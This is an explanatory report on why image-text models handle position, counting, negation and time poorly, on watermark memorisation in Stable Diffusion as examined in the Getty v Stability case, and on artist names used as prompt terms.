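Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) apply Grice's account to captions in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*. They also use his other maxims, that speakers should have evidence for what they say (quality), keep to the point (relevance) and be clear (manner). Rudinger (2017), in lecture slides on reporting bias, includes avoiding ambiguity and being brief under manner.

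For a picture of two animals, most people would write "a cat and a dog" instead of "a cat left of a dog". The longer caption gives a detail nobody asked for, and it's unclear whether "left" means the viewer's left or the dog's. When people do mention position, they usually locate the smaller thing by the larger one, so they hardly ever write "a bed under a poster" instead of "a poster above a bed".

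Caption writers often put "a group of cats" instead of "six cats" because counting takes effort and most readers don't need the number. They also tend to leave out what happened before and after a photograph was taken. If it shows a boy throwing a ball, the writer would have to guess what came before, and what happens next is too obvious to mention.

Every picture lacks countless things, so people mention an absence only when a reader would expect the thing to be there. Van Miltenburg, Morante and Elliott (2016), in *Pragmatic factors in image description*, found negations in 0.56% of the captions in Flickr30K, a set of photographs described by paid workers. Nearly a third of these negations were about people not wearing shirts. Each photograph had five captions by different workers, and when any contained a negation, usually only one did. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in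 image descriptions* (2017) reports similar uses in Dutch and German. Speakers of English, Dutch and German all described a man with two prosthetic legs as having no legs.

Grice's maxims are flexible enough to explain almost any omission after the fact. For example, Kamath and colleagues say that "left of" would break the maxim of quality by giving one animal undue importance, but the maxim of relevance seems to fit at least as well. Their counts and experiments are better evidence than how well each omission matches a particular maxim.

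### How rare the words are

Kamath and colleagues searched several training sets for words such as "under" and "left of", the numbers from two to ten, "not" and "n't", and "before" and "after". Many matches have nothing to do with the picture, as in "jeans under $25", so the researchers read 100 matches for each skill in each dataset and reduced the totals accordingly. The table shows the resulting estimates.

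| Training text | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B (alt text) | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| COCO (captions by paid workers) | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Data for the chatbot LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Data for the chatbot Molmo | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

For comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION-2B's captions. But 0.1% of LAION-2B is about two million captions, so the training data contains many examples of these words.

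The figures for negation are probably too low because the search left out "no" and "without", which made up more than half of the negations in Flickr30K. In COCO, the search found negation words in 0.2% of captions, while van Miltenburg and colleagues had found them in 0.54% using a longer list of words. Negation would still be rare in LAION-2B even if the true figure were three times the estimate.

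The captions that do contain these words aren't always good examples. *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023), an earlier study of position, found that LAION's captions follow no single convention for whose left or right they mean. One caption containing "behind" repeats a joke printed on the image about a late bus, but the picture shows no bus.

Captions written by a model have similar gaps, which matters to developers who replace alt text with them. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training data and was instructed to mention counts and relative positions. Negation and time were still rare. Number words appeared in 12.4% of the data, but only about half of those uses were real counts of something in the picture, compared with nearly all in COCO. Many of the rest were mistakes, and some descriptions put an object on the left when it was on the right. Kamath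 and colleagues blame GPT-4's own weakness at these skills. A model trained on a caption with the wrong position learns no more about left and right than it would if the caption left the position out.

### Four tests

To see whether models lack the skills that captions seldom teach, Kamath and colleagues adapted four existing benchmarks:

- **Position:** about 400 photographs of household objects, each with four captions that differ only in "on", "under", "left of" or "right of".
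- **Number:** 507 images, each with nine captions giving a count from 2 to 10. Chatbots gave a number instead, because they did better that way.
- **Negation:** 800 pictures of objects, each with four captions of the form "a photo of a banana that is not blue". Three of them deny something true of the object.
- **Time:** 200 images, each with one caption that places it before an event and one that places it after.

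The CLIP models in the table are OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, trained on LAION-2B. The table shows two of the five the researchers tested and some of the chatbots.

| Model | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% | 11.1% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.6% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 58.5% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 26.0% | 60.0% | 13.2% | 59.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 61.7% | 48.9% | 28.4% | 74.5% |
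| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6% | 83.8% | 41.3% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 90.9% | 22.2% | 95.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6% | 88.2% | 64.7% | 97.0% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The five sizes of CLIP scored between 11.5% and 13.2% on negation, about half of what guessing would give. To score that badly, a model has to recognise what is in the picture and choose the wrong caption because of it. Suppose a picture shows a ripe, curved, yellow banana, and the four captions say that it is not yellow, not ripe, not curved and not blue. A model that ignores "not" picks the caption whose property best fits the picture, such as "not yellow". It is right only when it matches the picture to "blue". If it matches the picture to one of the three true properties 88% of the time, it will score 12%.

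Kamath and colleagues confirmed that this happens. CLIP's score on negated properties was roughly 100 minus its score on recognising the properties. It passed the negation test on the pictures where it had failed to recognise the property.

Most of CLIP's scores on position and time are close to chance. With 200 two-way questions, guessing would often score anywhere from 43 to 57%. Scores on counting were much higher, which fits the larger share of captions that mention numbers, but the test favours these models because its images originally came from LAION.

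The chatbots' skills also roughly match what their training data mention. Molmo's data mention numbers almost three times as often as LLaVA-1.5's, and Molmo counts much better. Molmo is also far better at position, although its captions mention position less often. Its training data include coordinates that show where objects are, which the keyword search didn't count. The two chatbots differ in many other ways too, so the scores show only a correlation between rare words and weak skills.

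### Larger models and translated captions

The researchers then compared 32 OpenCLIP models, trained on 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion pairs from LAION. The models also differed in size and in how many examples they processed during training, from 3 billion to 34 billion.

Errors on ImageNet fell steeply as training used more computing power, but errors on position and time didn't fall. Counting improved, but so slowly that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. The error rate on negation stayed near 87%.

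A larger sample of alt text contains more examples of every word, but "under" remains just as rare relative to "black". Kamath and colleagues conclude that scale alone can't solve the problem, but acknowledge that such trends may not hold at much larger scales. All 32 models also had the same kind of contrastive training, so the result doesn't show whether the captions or the training method limited them.

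A version of CLIP ViT-B/32 whose training data included captions translated into English from other languages did worse on position (27.4%), number (23.3%) and time (51.5%) than the version without them. The translations should have helped if writers in other languages mentioned what English speakers leave out. The negation score rose from 11.5% to 15.5%, but a model that ignores "not" can also improve on this test by getting worse at recognising properties.

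Kamath and colleagues infer that speakers of all languages omit these kinds of information. One model is weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially since they don't report how often the translated captions contain the relevant words. The Dutch and German descriptions support the claim more directly, but only for negation and only in two languages closely related to English.

### Asking people to mention them

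If people leave details out of captions because nobody needs to know them, they should include those details when asked. Kamath and colleagues paid participants to write captions of at least eight words for the same 100 photographs from COCO. Each group received one of four sets of instructions. Three came from earlier projects, including PixMo, the data collected for Molmo. The researchers wrote the fourth, which asked for all four kinds of information. The table shows the percentage of captions that contained each kind.

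| Kind of information | COCO's instructions | LLaVA-1.5's | PixMo's | Kamath and colleagues' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8% | 17% | 21% | 14% |
| Number | 23% | 38% | 43% | 39% |
| Negation | 2% | 3% | 12% | 52% |
| Time | 2% | 0% | 1% | 44% |

The instructions from LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo asked for counts and positions, and people gave more of both. Negation rose from 2% to 52% and time from 2% to 44% when the instructions asked for them. COCO's instructions told workers not to describe what might have happened in the past or future, so its 2% for time doesn't quite reflect what people would write without that rule. But the LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions produced no more mentions of time than COCO's did.

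Asking for longer captions recovered only some of this information. The researchers repeated the COCO instructions for 50 of the photographs but required at least 50 words. Ten captions mentioned position and 25 gave a count, about twice the original rates, but none used negation or referred to time.

This increase is the study's best evidence for why the words are missing. The photographs stayed the same, so a different choice of pictures can't explain it, and it shows that people can easily put such information into words. However, the participants weren't writing alt text for their own web pages. Someone selling boots has a further reason to leave out where the boots are standing, since the customer only wants to know about the boots.

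Kamath and colleagues couldn't afford to collect a large training set this way, so they instead trained LLaVA-1.5 further on 26,000 examples, including 9,000 counting questions from an existing dataset, TallyQA. This brought the share of examples about counting to 39%, the same as in the captions written under their instructions. Accuracy on the counting test rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. After training on the same amount of LLaVA's usual data, with 6.9% about counting, accuracy was 50.7%.

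Of the two trained versions, the one with nearly six times the share of counting data scored only 3.7 percentage points higher, a difference of about 19 of the 507 images. None of the added examples were captions that people wrote under the new instructions, and the researchers didn't repeat the test for position, negation or time. It is still unknown how much a model would gain from the captions they recommend.

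### Bags of words

Another explanation is that the problem comes more from contrastive training. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) argue that this training does little to make a model learn how the words in a caption relate to each other. The model can treat the caption as a bag of words, ignoring their order.

Contrastive training does little to teach a model prepositions, because the captions in a batch rarely differ only in a preposition. Suppose a model that ignores prepositions has to match a photograph with "a mug under a table". The other 32,767 captions in the batch are about boots, dogs and birthday parties, so "mug" and "table" are enough to identify the right one. Ignoring "under" raises the loss only if the batch also contains "a mug on a table". Both captions then get the same score, so the right one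 gets a probability of at most one half, and the loss for that match is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If one image-caption pair in 10,000 has such a near-duplicate in its batch, ignoring prepositions adds only about 0.00007 to the average loss.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested whether models need word order by shuffling the words in the captions of two standard datasets. Most models still matched captions to images almost as well as before. The researchers then built a test in which a model must choose between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP did only slightly better than guessing on many of the relations tested.

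To remedy this, they trained CLIP further, adding captions with swapped words to each batch. The new model, NegCLIP, scored 81% on relations, up from 63%, and 71% on matching properties to objects, up from 62%. These gains may be misleading, because the false captions in the tests are often strange sentences. *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reports that a language model without access to the pictures scored 86% and 84% on the same two tests. NegCLIP may therefore have learned partly to spot odd sentences. On the 2023 benchmark of photographed household objects, where no caption is so absurd, it scored 34.4%, compared with 31.0% for ordinary CLIP.

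*Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) supports the bag-of-words explanation with a proof that a text encoder can satisfy the contrastive objective perfectly and still be unable to distinguish a caption from a version with words swapped, replaced or added. The proof shows that such an encoder can exist, but not that training usually produces one.

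### Changing the objective

Researchers can separate the two explanations by keeping the captions and changing the training objective. If missing words are the whole problem, a different objective shouldn't help much.

Tschannen and colleagues trained one model to match images with text, as CLIP does, and another to write the text word by word. Both trained on the same billion image and alt-text pairs, with about the same computing power. The captioning model has to predict every word, so a wrong guess at "under" adds to its loss even if the rest of the caption identifies the picture.

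They tested both on SugarCrepe, a benchmark designed so that a model can't find the false caption without looking at the image.

| How the false caption differs | Captioning model | Contrastive model |
|---|---|---|
| A word replaced | 88.2% | 82.0% |
| Words swapped | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| A detail added | 98.9% | 81.9% |

The captioning model learned far more about how words fit together than the other model did from the same alt text. The researchers trained both models from scratch and matched them closely, so the difference is strong evidence that the training objective matters. But the results don't include separate scores for number, negation or time, and a captioning model can't learn from words that the alt text leaves out.

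A captioning objective doesn't always help with position. In the 2023 tests by Kamath and colleagues, CoCa, a model trained with both contrastive and captioning objectives, averaged 41.0% accuracy, slightly below the 41.7% expected from guessing.

### Changing the captions

The opposite experiment keeps the contrastive objective and changes the captions. In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) used pictures of digits that varied in colour, size and thickness, and changed only how many of these properties the captions included. When the captions contained little beyond the digit's name, the model became biased towards the digit and away from its other properties. The image encoder processes each picture without access to its caption, so it does best by encoding mainly the details that captions usually include. The researchers found the same effect with captions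 from the web.

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) tested negation with NegBench, a benchmark of 79,000 examples. On one set of photographs, CLIP chose the right caption 82% of the time when that caption said what the picture contained, but only 3% of the time when it said what was absent. As in the tests by Kamath and colleagues, larger CLIP models did no better. Two medical models also did 16 and 33 percentage points worse when a question about chest X-rays included "not".

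Alhamoud and colleagues then used a detection program to check that certain objects were absent from images, and had a language model write new captions mentioning their absence, such as one describing a beach without people. The table shows how further training affected OpenAI's CLIP on four-way questions about COCO photographs.

| Further training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 39.2% |
| Original captions | 34.7% |
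| New captions with negation, same objective | 47.3% |
| As above, plus questions with one right and three wrong captions | 54.4% |

With the objective unchanged, the new captions gave 12.6 points more than the original ones, so the missing words matter. Adding the multiple-choice questions gained another 7.1 points, but this changed both the captions and the objective, so we can't tell which was responsible. Alhamoud and colleagues attribute the original failure to training data, while *Bi-MCQ* (2026) cites their benchmark as a sign of a deeper problem in how models compare images and text.

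Position was harder to teach. In 2023, Kamath and colleagues trained CLIP further on 4 million LAION captions containing prepositions, but its average score on three tests rose from 41.8% to only 42.2%. They then added a false copy of each caption with the preposition reversed, so that the model could no longer ignore the preposition. CLIP narrowed the choice to the true caption and its copy but couldn't reliably learn which was right. This suggests that the rarity of prepositions wasn't the only cause, since every caption now contained one and the training objective required the model to use it. The captions' inconsistent use of "left" and "right" may also have made the task impossible in some cases.

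"Under" may be a harder word than "black". A black shoe and a black horse share a colour, but a ball under a desk looks quite different from a ball under water. When the researchers recoloured objects in their photographs and had CLIP choose among four colours, it was right every time. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) raises the further possibility that comparing one image vector with one text vector can't represent properties, positions and negation together, however good the training.

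These experiments suggest that both explanations are partly right and that the two causes reinforce each other. People seldom write "under", and when they do, a contrastive model can usually find the picture from the rest of the caption. Kamath and colleagues make this second point in the appendix to their 2026 paper.

A better test, which none of these studies ran, would combine the two experiments. Researchers could pair one set of images with both the original alt text and new captions written under the 2026 instructions, then train a contrastive model and a captioning model on each version. Scores on the four benchmarks would then show how much the captions and the type of model each contribute.

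### The same skills in late 2026

The commercial models in the 2026 study date from 2024, and nobody appears to have published results for current models on the same four tests. Several of the old models already scored almost perfectly on the position test, including Gemini 1.5 Flash at 98.5%. Newer benchmarks are harder, so lower scores on them don't mean models have become worse.

On *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026), which tests predictions about where things will be, the best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 58.0%, which is 29 points below people and well above the 25.9% expected from guessing. *Space-X* (2026) reports that on questions that involve matching several views of a scene, GPT-6-sol scored 45.9 by itself and 78.6 as part of a system that gathers evidence step by step. The system didn't retrain the model on better captions, which means that much of the difficulty at this level must have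 causes other than the captions.

How accurately models count depends heavily on the kind of picture. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 gave the exact number for 72% of pictures of dots and 74% of ordinary photographs, but only 24% of images from FSC-147, which includes many crowded scenes. In video, *CountVideoBench* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact number in only 27.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 25.7%. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) found that chatbots had some of the smallest average counting errors, and credits this partly to the large amount of counting data in their training. That would fit the advice to collect such data on purpose, but the companies don't publish their training data.

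Negation is still a problem for many models. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models that answer questions about images and found that, as model size increased, performance on negated questions first fell and then rose. So scale may eventually help such models, even though it did little for CLIP. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested open and commercial models on questions and their negated versions, and found that the models changed their answers in only 29 to 63% of cases. Four of its six sources of questions involve no images, so captions can't be the only reason that models mishandle negation.

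## Stock-photo captions, keywords and watermarks

Ordinary captions seldom mention numbers or absences, but stock-photo agencies ask for both. These agencies license pictures to advertisers, publishers and other buyers, who find them by keyword search. In *Maximize metadata to get discovered*, Adobe advises the photographers and illustrators who supply the pictures to add the keyword "no people" or "nobody" when a picture shows no one, which lets a designer search for an empty beach.

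### Writing for buyers

A stock picture usually has a title or description and a separate list of keywords. In *Tips for effective titles and keywords* (updated August 2026), Adobe asks for a short, literal title, ideally under 70 characters. Contributors can add up to 49 keywords, and the first ten have the most influence on search. Keywords can give the number of people, the setting, the camera angle or an idea such as "solitude" or "milestone". In *Description and Keyword Best Practices*, Shutterstock asks for 7 to 50 keywords, including feelings and associations, and for descriptions that read like news headlines.

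Concept keywords such as "success" help buyers who have an idea but no particular picture in mind. Someone illustrating an article about success might accept a climber on a summit or a runner at a finishing line, and the keyword brings up both. A model trained on such keywords would learn what photographers think success looks like. Agencies do limit which keywords can be added, and Shutterstock's example of keyword spam is a pattern of Shiba Inu dogs tagged with "cats", "doctor" and "Husky".

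Stock text also avoids some words that shops use. Shutterstock doesn't allow brand or product names in the text of commercial pictures, and Adobe tells contributors to leave out the names of artists and real people as well. A phone that a shop would list by its model name is therefore likely to be a "smartphone" in a stock library. Google's researchers made a similar change to alt text for Conceptual Captions, but in stock libraries the photographers do it themselves.

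Adobe's *Keyword tutorial* also asks contributors to describe people's age, gender and ethnicity when people are the main subject. Adobe (2021) told contributors to base these keywords on fact and on the model release, the form in which a person agrees to the commercial use of a picture. Stocksy, another agency, tells contributors to leave these keywords out because it adds them automatically from the release.

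Stock-photo keywords that name white people's race could, in principle, counteract the white default in ordinary captions. One of Adobe's examples shows an older woman flexing her muscles on a beach, and "Caucasian" is among the first ten keywords. But the title, "Senior woman flexing her muscles on beach", gives her age and gender and leaves out her race. Training on the keywords would pair images of white people with the word for their race, which training on the titles might not do, so it matters which text an agency's website puts in the alt attribute.

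### A marked picture with a clean caption

Getty Images, one of the largest agencies, puts the caption there, according to the High Court of Justice's 2025 judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, Getty's case against the company behind Stable Diffusion. Getty's captions range from short generic phrases to long, detailed descriptions. Those for news, sport and entertainment follow a house style that gives the person, action, event, date and place.

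Every picture on the public pages of Getty and its sister site iStock has a watermark, a translucent grey banner with the agency's name on it. Photographs also show the photographer's name. Customers have to buy a licence to get a copy without the banner. Caption writers have no reason to mention the banner, since buyers search for what is in the photograph. A crawler therefore collects watermarked pictures with text that leaves out the watermark.

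A model that learns by removing noise has to reproduce the whole picture, including the banner. The caption doesn't mention the banner, so the model can only link it to whatever words tend to accompany it. Suppose 10,000 training captions contain "vector art" (drawings made of lines and curves that can be enlarged without blurring), and 6,000 of the pictures carry iStock's banner. A model that had learned these pairs perfectly would add the banner to about 60% of the pictures it made when a user typed "vector art".

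The technical experts in the case, Hany Farid for Getty and Thomas Brox for Stability, agreed that Stable Diffusion generates what look like Getty watermarks because it trained on pictures with those watermarks. They attributed this to memorisation, in which a network uses some of its weights to store a particular pattern. If a model trains on one marked picture many times, it will memorise the whole picture. To learn the watermark by itself, it probably has to train on many different marked pictures with different captions. The experts cited a study in which models had memorised images that occurred between 200 and 3,000 times in the training data, but they couldn't say whether the same numbers apply to watermarks.

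### What users saw

Stable Diffusion's first public versions came out in August 2022. On 27 August a Reddit user posted four pictures of a factory, made with a prompt beginning "vector art", and at least one clearly had iStock's watermark. In September someone messaged Emad Mostaque, Stability's chief executive, to warn that prompts containing "vector art" very frequently produced a repeated iStock mark. In October another user told Getty about a prompt that produced the iStock mark on well over half of the images.

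Version 2.1 added Getty's watermark to images for prompts with no obvious connection to stock agencies. One was "photo of two girls hugging". Another asked for a Japanese temple garden with cherry blossom, and the user reported that half the images had something like Getty's grey stamp. Brox accepted that neither prompt had the features he had described in his report as making a watermark more likely.

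Some users tried to remove the marks with a negative prompt, which lists things the model should avoid. One wrote that "watermark" or "text" usually worked. Another still got marks after entering "watermark", and the user with the temple garden still got a ghostly stamp after entering "text". The prompts may have failed partly because stock captions don't call the banner a "watermark", and a negative prompt can only work if the model connects the word with the thing. Developers who write new captions can add the word.

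### The experiments

Farid and Getty's solicitors tried to produce watermarks with seven versions of Stable Diffusion. They used captions copied from Getty's websites, the same captions reworded by ChatGPT, and prompts devised by Ms Varty, a witness for Getty. The table shows how many watermarked images Getty relied on for each version that produced any.

| Version | Copied captions | Reworded captions | Devised prompts |
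|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 1.3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 1.4 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| 2.0 | 8 | None reported | 8 |
| 2.1 | 9 | 9 | 4 |

These counts can't be turned into rates, and both experts said the experiments showed only that the model could produce watermarks. They also agreed that Getty's prompts probably make the marks look more common than they are, since a Getty caption is more likely than other text to produce a Getty watermark. Brox didn't expect the rewording to matter much, because the model responds mainly to the concepts in a caption. The similar counts for copied and reworded captions fit that view.

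The devised prompts show more about the role of words. In each of versions 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, three images from prompts containing "news photo" had Getty's mark, and one from a prompt containing "vector art" had iStock's. This matches the two sites' collections, since Getty's has many news photographs and iStock's includes vector files. Three "vector art" images are weak evidence by themselves, but users had reported the same link between that phrase and iStock.

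In one of its own experiments, Stability took 1,000 random prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts that people had entered in the early versions, and generated 4,000 images with each of versions 1.4, 2.1, XL 1.0 and 1.6. None had a watermark, but the test was too small to rule out a low rate that would still produce many watermarked images. If n independent trials produce no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which is 0.3% for 1,000 prompts. According to Getty, users of DreamStudio, Stability's own image website, had made 170 million images by October 2022, so a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 17,000 watermarked images. Both experts also thought that DiffusionDB leaned towards artists' prompts, and Brox agreed that the result probably underestimates how common watermarks are.

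Stability also tested 525 prompts that matched Getty captions and came from users of Getty's own image generator. They produced at most one watermarked image. Getty's experiments probably gave a different result because they used a different kind of caption. Varty had taken long news and event captions from a legal complaint, and Getty believed that these were in LAION's datasets. Users of Getty's generator had less reason to copy such captions, because Getty trained it on stock pictures rather than news photographs.

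### Were the prompts contrived?

For each version and each agency's mark, Getty had to show that at least one user in the United Kingdom had probably generated a watermark. Stability argued that real users don't write prompts like Getty's. Varty accepted in cross-examination that her only aim had been to get watermarks, and that she wouldn't have rejected a prompt that produced them because the pictures were ugly or absurd.

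Getty replied that someone who wants a free version of a stock photo might paste in its caption. It had searched 470,000 prompts from its own generator and found 690, or about 15 in every 10,000, that shared at least five words with a Getty caption. In a sample of 10,000 prompts from Stable Diffusion's users, only one did, and it was a phrase anyone might write, "a flower in the middle of the desert". The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, concluded that Stable Diffusion's users behave differently from Getty's and that there was no evidence of them copying captions. But the sample came from people using versions XL 1.0 and 1.6 in 2025, so it was an imperfect guide to the period that mattered.

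The judge therefore set aside the copied and reworded captions, along with prompts that imitated Getty's house style. He or she accepted the prompts with "vector art" and "news photo" because real users had typed both phrases. One user had included "news photo" in a prompt for a picture of Donald Trump behind bars, and version 1.5 produced an image with a Getty watermark.

A contrived prompt can show that a model has learned a watermark and which words make it appear, but it is poor evidence of how often people see watermarks in generated images.

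### Removing the watermarks

Stability knew about the problem before launch. In July 2022 an employee wrote that a watermark was appearing in about one in every 20 to 25 architectural pictures. From version 1.2 on, the developers trained on data filtered to remove images with an estimated chance of more than 50% of having a watermark, but the filter missed some. Version 1.2 also continued the training of version 1.1, for which the High Court of Justice found no evidence of filtering, so it may still have reproduced watermarks learned from the earlier data.

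In February 2023, a developer who was training a later model wrote that watermarks were in "half of the data". A month later, an image made during the development of version XL had a Getty watermark even though the team had already removed Getty's pictures. A colleague blamed copies that people post to Pinterest, which supplied many of LAION-5B's pictures. Blocking an agency's website doesn't remove such copies from the data.

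A member of the team said that one early version of XL put a watermark on every other image, but that they had not yet seen one from its successor. The team also had trouble with furniture appearing at random in pictures. One member suspected that the cause was a tool they called the "watermark killer", which the judge took to be a filter or something similar.

The cleaning seems to have worked. Getty tried 2,600 times to get watermarks from XL 1.0 and 1.6 and relied on none of the results. Separate experiments for another part of its case produced four watermarked pictures. One, from XL, showed the actor Donald Glover, and three, from version 1.6, showed the Gabba, a stadium in Brisbane. One of the Gabba prompts ended with "Getty Images stock photo".

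This comes close to a retraining test, though the developers also changed other things between versions. Other explanations are still much less plausible here than for most biases, because a model can hardly draw a particular company's banner unless its training images included it, whereas any model might show boots on a white background.

### The ruling and the appeal

Getty won only part of its trade mark claim. The High Court of Justice found that Stability had infringed iStock's marks through versions 1.x, where people used them through Stability's own services, and Getty's marks through versions 2.x. It based these findings on particular images, including one of the temple gardens. The claims about XL and 1.6 failed for lack of evidence that any real user in the country had generated a watermark with them. Getty also failed to show that the watermarks had harmed its reputation or given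 Stability an unfair advantage.

The judge called the findings "historic and extremely limited in scope" and said it was impossible to know how many similar watermarks users had generated. The ruling doesn't establish how often this happened, because one probable user was enough to meet the legal test.

The court didn't rule on Getty's main copyright claims. Getty dropped the claim about training because there was no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the United Kingdom. The court dismissed a remaining claim that Stable Diffusion is itself an "infringing copy" of Getty's pictures, because the model doesn't store them.

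Both sides sought to appeal, according to Fairhurst's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* (2026). CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* dates the hearing on permission to 16 and 17 December 2025. The judge turned down Stability's challenge to the trade mark findings and saw no prospect of overturning the factual findings about use in the United Kingdom, according to the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*. Getty got permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", so the appeal is about copyright and not the watermarks. Tobitt (2025) quotes the judge as saying this issue could have "far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) announced the Court of Appeal hearing.

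### Shutterstock's name in generated video

Watermarks also appeared in generated video. University of Oxford researchers introduced the WebVid dataset in 2021, and it grew to more than ten million short, captioned clips, all taken from Shutterstock's public previews. The previews had the company's name across the picture, but the captions described only the scene. In 2023, Alibaba's ModelScope released a text-to-video model trained partly on WebVid, and many of the clips it generated showed a recognisable Shutterstock mark.

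Whether Stable Diffusion produced a watermark depended heavily on the prompt, because only some of its training pictures had one. Nearly every clip in WebVid had one, so no particular words in the captions distinguished watermarked clips from clean ones. A model trained on these clips should therefore learn the watermark as part of what a video looks like and add it to almost any subject.

AnimateDiff, a 2023 paper on turning image generators into video generators, still used WebVid but worked around its watermarks. It first trained a small extra module to learn the look of the clips, including the watermarks, and then trained the part that handles motion. It left the extra module out when generating videos.

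### Models trained on licensed stock

An agency that trains a model on its own library can use the original pictures, which don't have the previews' watermarks. Getty launched two image generators in 2023, developed with the chipmaker Nvidia and trained on Getty's licensed creative library. Adobe trained its first Firefly image model on Adobe Stock, along with openly licensed and out-of-copyright pictures. The titles and keywords in stock libraries still follow the rules for contributors, though, and the pictures still show what photographers expected buyers to want.

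The keywords may help a model learn some skills, such as counting, but only if its developers train on them and not just on the titles.

Concept words are more likely to teach a model stereotypes. If most pictures tagged "teamwork" show smiling people around a laptop, a model will probably draw that scene when given the word, even if the pictures were licensed. Agencies' rules can't fully prevent this. In its 2021 guide, Adobe told contributors that titles and keywords shouldn't perpetuate stereotypes, but accurate words can still accompany a stereotyped scene. If photographers mostly cast women as nurses, the keywords "nurse" and "woman" are correct for each picture, and the model still learns the imbalance.

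Posed scenes are much harder to trace than watermarks. A company that licenses a picture of an office meeting gets a copy without a watermark and may put it on its website with its own alt text, such as "Our team". When a crawler collects that copy, nothing in the image-text pair identifies the agency. To measure the influence of stock photography, researchers would first have to find these copies, for instance by comparing a dataset's images with an agency's catalogue. They could then train one model with the stock pictures and another with the same number of other pictures for the same words, and compare the two models' images of a nurse or a meeting.

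## Artist names and site phrases that work as prompt commands

Stable Diffusion users who typed "vector art" could get a watermark they didn't want. Other phrases spread because users liked the results. The best known is the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish illustrator of fantasy games. Heikkilä (2022) reports in *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it*, an article for MIT Technology Review, that people had used his name in about 93,000 prompts by mid-September 2022, less than a month after the model's public release. The figure comes from Lexica, a website that tracked more than 10 million of the model's images and prompts. The names of Michelangelo, Picasso and Leonardo da Vinci each appeared in about 2,000 prompts or fewer.

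When Rutkowski searched the web for his name, he found pictures that had it attached but weren't his. A crawler that collects such pages will pair his name with generated images, so putting it in prompts can also affect the training data of later models.

### Why this artist?

Heikkilä gives four reasons why Rutkowski's name is popular in prompts. Rutkowski's pictures look striking, and many of them are online in good quality. An earlier image generator, Disco Diffusion, used his name in an example prompt. He also added English alt text when uploading his work, which made the pictures easy to scrape.

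The alt text may explain how the model learned Rutkowski's name, since LAION drew its main selection for image generation from English captions. It can't explain why people typed his name more often than Picasso's, which must be in far more captions. *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion* describes a search engine that Willison built with the writer and technologist Andy Baio for 12,096,835 of the training captions. Only 15 of those captions mention Rutkowski, while 9,268 mention the American painter Thomas Kinkade.

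Example prompts are a better explanation for the name's popularity. Disco Diffusion's default prompt, as listed on Replicate's *nightmareai/disco-diffusion* page, describes a lighthouse in a sea of blood "by greg rutkowski and thomas kinkade, Trending on artstation". Anyone who ran the program without changing the prompt saw an image made with Rutkowski's name. Baio's *Opening the Pandora’s Box of AI Art* (2022) adds that NightCafe, a commercial image service, recommended Rutkowski and other living artists to its customers.

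Users also added Rutkowski's name to prompts that had little to do with his subjects. *Best Prompts for Text-to-Image Models and How to Find Them* (Pavlichenko and Ustalov, 2022) quotes a prompt for a painting of a calico cat that names five artists, including Rutkowski. Many users had apparently come to use his name as a general way to ask for a polished picture.

### The name stops working

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, and users soon noticed that "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" no longer gave the expected look. Rutkowski and other artists had asked the company to remove their work, so many people assumed it had. Harrison Dupré's article about someone who built a separate generator for Rutkowski's style reflects that assumption in its headline, *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System After He Begs to Be Removed*.

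Stability AI gave a different account. Its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* doesn't mention artists, but it announces a new text encoder, OpenCLIP, which LAION had developed to replace OpenAI's CLIP. Emad Mostaque, its founder, said the company had neither blocked artists' names nor removed their work, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. He blamed the new encoder, writing that "OpenAI had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not". *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint* (Meyer, 2022) reports the same explanation, but adds that Mostaque was less keen to discuss whether the company also wanted to avoid lawsuits.

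Mostaque must have inferred his claim about OpenAI's data from how the model behaved, since he acknowledged that the data's contents were unknown.

### Where the association was stored

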